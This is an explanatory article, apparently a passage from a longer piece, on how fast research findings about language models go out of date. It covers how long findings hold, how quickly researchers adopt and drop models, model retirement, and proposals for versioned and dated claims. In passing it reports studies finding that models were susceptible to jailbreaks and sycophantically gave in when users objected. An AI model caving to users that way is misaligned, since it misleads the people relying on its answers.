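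The 15-month figure covers all 50 findings and is the age by which more than half had lost much of their effect, whether they had weakened or expired. The 16-month figure leaves out the 28 findings that haven't expired, so it can't be the average life of a finding. If four of ten findings expired after 16 months on average and the other six still held after 24, the ten would already have lasted nearly 21 months on average, and that average would keep rising.

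The end date of the analysis also lowers the average. A paper from October 2025 was less than a year old on 30 September 2026, so its finding was counted only if it had expired in less than 12 months. Findings that last longer aren't counted until they expire. If Queen and Zou repeated the calculation for the same 50 findings in 2028, they would probably get a longer average.

Neither figure reliably predicts how long a single finding will stay true. The finding that models overcomplicate simple maths lasted about six weeks, while the finding that they disproportionately often describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. That is close to the longest period the analysis could have measured, since its oldest papers date from late 2022. Turner overstated the results by subtitling the blog post about the analysis "Most claims about LLMs don't hold up a few months after publication".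 Fifteen months is more than a few, and a weakened finding, such as susceptibility to jailbreaks, is still partly true.

### How quickly scientists take up and drop a model

A finding that no longer holds for newer models still matters to anyone who uses an older one. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measured how long researchers keep using a model by tracking 62 models through the scientific literature from 2019 to 2025. Trišović found 108,514 papers on Semantic Scholar that cited these models. She then used GPT-4.1-mini to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether the researchers had used the model to produce their results or had only mentioned it. By this classification, 22,504 papers had used one.

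For each model, Trišović fitted a curve to the number of papers using it each year. Use typically rises, peaks and falls. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after 4.0 years, those from 2021 after 2.9 and those from 2023 after 1.5. With each later year of release, the time to the peak fell by 27% and the lifespan, meaning the time use stays above half its peak, fell by 23%. At that rate, lifespans more than halve every three years. The year of release predicted a model's lifespan better than its size, its design or whether its weights were open.

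The figure for 2023 is the least certain. Models from that year had at most three yearly counts by the end of 2025, and Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, which removes models that were slow to catch on from the most recent years. When Trišović required a longer history for every model, the trend weakened only modestly, which supports the general shortening more than the exact figure of 1.5 years. The sample contains no models from 2024 or later.

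Software companies switch models much faster than researchers, who have to start a study again if they change models halfway through. Vercel, whose service connects developers to many companies' models, put a model's half-life at about six weeks in its November 2026 report, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. Vercel's customers probably switch more readily than most, because its service makes switching easy.

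A finding can expire while scientists are still using the model it describes. Suppose researchers' use of a 2023 model peaks 18 months after its release. If a paper reports one of the model's faults six months after release and the finding lasts another 16 months, the finding expires at month 22, only four months after the peak.

### How old the tested model is when the paper appears

Turner's example of slow publishing is the PLOS One paper from April 2026, which compared doctoral students with generative AI on life-science exam questions. The students did better on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions, largely because the AI was poor at identifying and explaining experimental controls. The only model tested was GPT-4o, which was 23 months old when the paper was published. Turner does not object to the design, and the paper acknowledges the limitation in its discussion section. Turner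 had made a similar complaint about OpenScholar, a system for summarising scientific literature. Its developers reported that it avoided invented references better than a leading model, which was also GPT-4o.

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) looked at 40 publications that tested language models and appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. For each one, Iacono counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to publication.

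| | Number | Median age of the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| All | 40 | 281 days |

The ages ranged from 11 to 939 days. In 35 of the 40 publications, at least one tested model already had a successor from the same family, but only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. Publishing quickly after acceptance doesn't help much. One paper appeared three days after its acceptance, but the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old.

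The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index of ability. After GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median stay in first place was about seven weeks. At that rate, eight models could take the lead in the thirteen months between a model's release and the publication of a typical journal article about it.

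Iacono chose the 40 publications for variety and coded them alone, so the medians describe only this set. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) covers 18,574 papers evaluating language models, published between January 2022 and April 2026. It uses the Epoch index to compare the tested models with the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

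The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of the test, and they had to estimate it for the rest. Among 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third as large. The estimated dates may have been too late, in which case the tested models were compared with better ones than existed at the time. Or researchers who report dates may also choose newer models. Either way, the typical paper tested a model well below the best available.

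### When nobody can repeat the test

Companies also withdraw models, and then outsiders can't check a result on the system that produced it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often this happens. They had GPT-4o pick out the models named in 61,077 PubMed abstracts published between 2022 and March 2026, and checked 50 of its extractions by hand. They then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common models. This gave them 8,931 model mentions in 5,242 papers.

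In 42% of the mentions, the company withdrew the model, or planned to, no more than two years after the paper came out. This includes the 2.9% in which the model was already unavailable on the day of publication. The table lists some of the models, with their withdrawal dates as of July 2026.

| Model | Papers | Retirement date | Average time from publication to retirement | Papers published after retirement |
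|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 23 October 2026 | 660 days | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1,302 | None announced | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | 23 October 2026 | 708 days | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 172 | 28 October 2025 | 98 days | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 11 December 2026 | 345 days | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 24 September 2025 | 58 days | 43 |

OpenAI gave GPT-4 Turbo and o1 the same October date as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. These four models account for about 44% of all the mentions, so whether anyone can repeat a large part of this research depends on one company's schedule for a single day.

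The 42% depends on an arbitrary two-year limit. A longer limit would give a higher share, because companies will presumably withdraw most of their closed models eventually. The study also relied on abstracts and left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude". Those papers are even harder to repeat, since nobody can tell which model they used.

Retirement doesn't make a finding false, but it rules out the best reproduction check, a rerun on the original model.

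### Putting the model and the date in the claim

The easiest remedy is to write more precisely. Iacono contrasts "Large language models achieve 68%", which goes out of date, with a sentence that says GPT-4o achieved 68% in September 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general, and the odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting which system a researcher tested and how.

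Reporting the exact model version takes only a few lines, though it may draw less attention, since "GPT-4o mini fails at diagnosis" makes a duller headline than "AI fails at diagnosis". It isn't always possible. Iacono used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT to help write the audit but couldn't report the exact version because ChatGPT didn't show it. The date also matters. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarm rate in the HALLMARK test, for instance, doubled in four months under the same model name.

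Naming the exact version of a model doesn't let others repeat a study once that model has been withdrawn. Wolfrath and colleagues therefore recommend using open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat years later, and storing a copy of the weights with the paper. But many people use closed products, and a test of an open model may be a poor guide to how those products behave. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, ask researchers to give specific reasons for their choice of model. That seems better than always preferring open models, because a study of what ChatGPT tells patients has to use ChatGPT.

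### Publishing before peer review

Turner's main advice is to post a preprint before peer review, or to skip peer review if the claims will be stale by the first round of revisions. Queen and Zou put their own analysis online without peer review. In Iacono's set, the newest model in the median preprint was 11 months younger than in the median journal article, a large gain given that the average expired finding lasted 16 months.

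People can start citing a preprint before anyone independent has checked it. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on how companies develop AI are internal to the companies, and argued that this makes peer-reviewed studies necessary. A company can also dismiss criticism of its product more easily if the criticism hasn't been peer reviewed. Even preprints can rely on old evidence. In three that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

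Iacono suggests that researchers post a dated preprint with the code and data, and leave the journal to examine the design and the conclusions meant to last. Most of the value of a measured rate of invented references is in the preprint. A year in review does less harm to an explanation of why models invent them.

### Rerunning tests and dating scores

Rerunning a test on each new model would show whether a finding still holds. Keeping all 50 Stanford findings current would take 50 experiments per model. If the leading model continues to change every seven weeks or so, testing only each new leader would take about 350 experiments a year. Few researchers will make a career of repeating these tests. AI companies have the means to do it, but Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that they spend their time "producing models that respond to observed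 problems".

Iacono considers full reruns after every release too costly and often unnecessary, and instead proposes choosing a small set of cases in advance, such as difficult or safety-critical ones. Only those would be run on a successor, and only when the conclusion is important and likely to change. Nobody has yet shown that such a sample predicts the result of a full rerun. It could also miss rare faults. For example, a model that invents 2% of its references has a 13% chance of producing 100 without inventing any. If the cases are published, later models may also be trained on them.

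Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, propose that every evaluation score carry an expiry date, a statement of what it covers and a grade for the strength of its evidence. A rating by crowd workers might be valid for weeks, a controlled study for months and a mathematical proof indefinitely. After the expiry date, readers would treat the score as uncertain, not as disproved. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that teams could make a score look current by rerunning a benchmark without changing anything of substance, but they reply that a rerun wouldn't raise the evidence grade. They haven't tested the scheme on a large scale.

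The Stanford lifetimes suggest a more basic difficulty: nobody knows what expiry date to set. A standard life of 15 months would have ended more than a year too late for the finding about overcomplicated maths and at least 21 months too early for the one about Black women. Iacono's version is more practical because it ties the review to an event, such as the release of a major successor or the withdrawal of the tested model. Frequent releases would still trigger many reviews, so authors would have to decide which releases matter.

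### What stays true for longer

An old result remains evidence about the model that was tested. Walters and Wilder's 55% figure still describes GPT-3.5 as of April 2023, and it helps explain invented references in papers from that period, but readers can no longer assume that it also describes newer models.

The old model may also still be in use. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which Turner calls "long-dead", from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*. But Wolfrath and colleagues list it as active, with no retirement date, for customers who use it through OpenAI's programming interface. When the PLOS One paper came out in April, its results no longer applied to a student using ChatGPT, but they could still apply to a teaching program a company had built on GPT-4o. Even among Vercel's fast-moving customers, 20% of teams were using Claude Haiku 4.5, a model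 about a year old. Open-weight models can stay in use as long as somebody keeps the files.

A conclusion isn't wrong just because it came from testing an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and they didn't rerun any of the experiments they counted. In the Stanford analysis, 11 of the 50 findings had kept most of their effect or grown stronger. Reiter sensibly recommends looking for behaviour that many models share, which is less likely to be a quirk of one product. Findings about shared behaviour may still not last. Many early models miscounted letters, for example, but that finding no longer holds.

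Findings about people and institutions probably stay true for longer. Iacono expects accuracy scores and rankings to change quickly, and results on trust, learning or the way a clinic works to last longer, but nobody has tested this. An Oxford University study described by Axios shows why the distinction can be hard to draw. It found that AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how users asked their questions. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose objected that its participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. A better model won't stop people from leaving out a symptom, so that part of the finding may well last. But a newer model might ask about the symptom, which would improve the advice even if users behaved the same way.

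The 2023 research on sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues found that models caved when users objected, which is now out of date. It also found evidence that people prefer agreeable replies. New models don't make that finding outdated, because it is about the human raters, and the 2026 study in Science also supports it.
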